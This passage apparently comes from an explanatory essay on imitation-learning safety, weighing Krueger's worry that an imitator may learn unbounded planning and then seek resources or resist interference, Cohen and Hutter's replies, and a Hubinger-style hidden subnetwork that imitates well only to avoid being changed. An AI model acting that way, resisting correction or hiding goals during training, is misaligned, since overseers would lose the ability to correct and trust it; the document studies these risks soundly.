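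Another worry is that the imitator may learn to plan differently from the person it imitates. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that, because people plan, a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should come to approximate the planning behind their actions, but is unlikely to get it exactly right. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without a limit. It could then have reasons to seek resources or resist interference that the person never had. Krueger presents this as a possibility and says he is quite uncertain how much it matters.

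Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule this planner out. Even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success, so a system capable of taking over the world should be able to detect the difference. They add that a model which predicts human behaviour in most contexts and unlimited planning in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. An advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change that would improve the model's accuracy.

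This answer is strong for a learner that has nearly finished learning from broad data. It is weaker if the learner has learned to plan but not yet learned the limits of human planning, or if it meets a situation where the recordings don't show those limits. Krueger and Christiano are concerned with imitation that falls short, whereas Cohen and Hutter mostly argue about imitation that succeeds. None of them settles the empirical question of how close practical training comes to success.

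Adversarial training tests whether an imitator can pass for the person, but that may not be enough to make the imitator safe. In the discussion under Krueger's post, one reader argued that if the person accepts correction, a discriminator should detect an imitator that doesn't, though it might need access to the imitator's internal states to catch subtle plans. Krueger answered that he didn't expect an ideal discriminator to be available in time. Real discriminators' scores also depend on lighting and pauses, as earlier sections showed, so a high or low score may have nothing to do with safety.

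### No explicit reward does not mean no goal

A system may pursue a goal even if its training returned no explicit reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and IQ-Learn all return none, although GAIL uses its discriminator as a temporary reward during training. GAIL's policy learns to collect that reward over many steps, and deleting the discriminator doesn't remove whatever the policy learned from it. IQ-Learn chooses actions by their estimated long-run value. Even a cloned policy may contain a planner if planning is the best way to predict what a demonstrator who plans will do.

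Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this last point briefly, arguing that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter answer that having this ability doesn't give the system a motive to use it. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Something else has to carry the plan out, and imitation gives the system no reason to do so just because the routine produced it. This doesn't rule out an imitator that pursues goals. If a developer connects an imitator of human planners to email and a bank account, it may well carry out plans, and the hope is that they will be plans a person would have chosen.

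Cohen and Hutter also consider an argument, adapted from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which part of a network has a different, hidden goal and imitates well during training only to avoid being changed. They object that this part would have no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next training update. Its only useful contribution during training would be to approve the imitation, which a constant could do equally well, so training should gradually remove this part. They grant that their objection is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to make when different functions share the same weights.

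The existence of an implicit reward doesn't settle the matter either, since one can be computed even from a policy consisting only of fixed habits. Changing the environment is more informative. Suppose "stay" in L begins to lead to R, as in the altered two-state world, and the imitator can observe this but receives no further training. A system with only habits repeats the old action probabilities and reaches R from L with probability 0.378. If the imitator changes its actions so that it still tends to reach R, that is evidence of a goal, even though training returned no explicit reward. Failing to adapt would be weaker evidence against a goal, because the system might pursue R but not have noticed the change.
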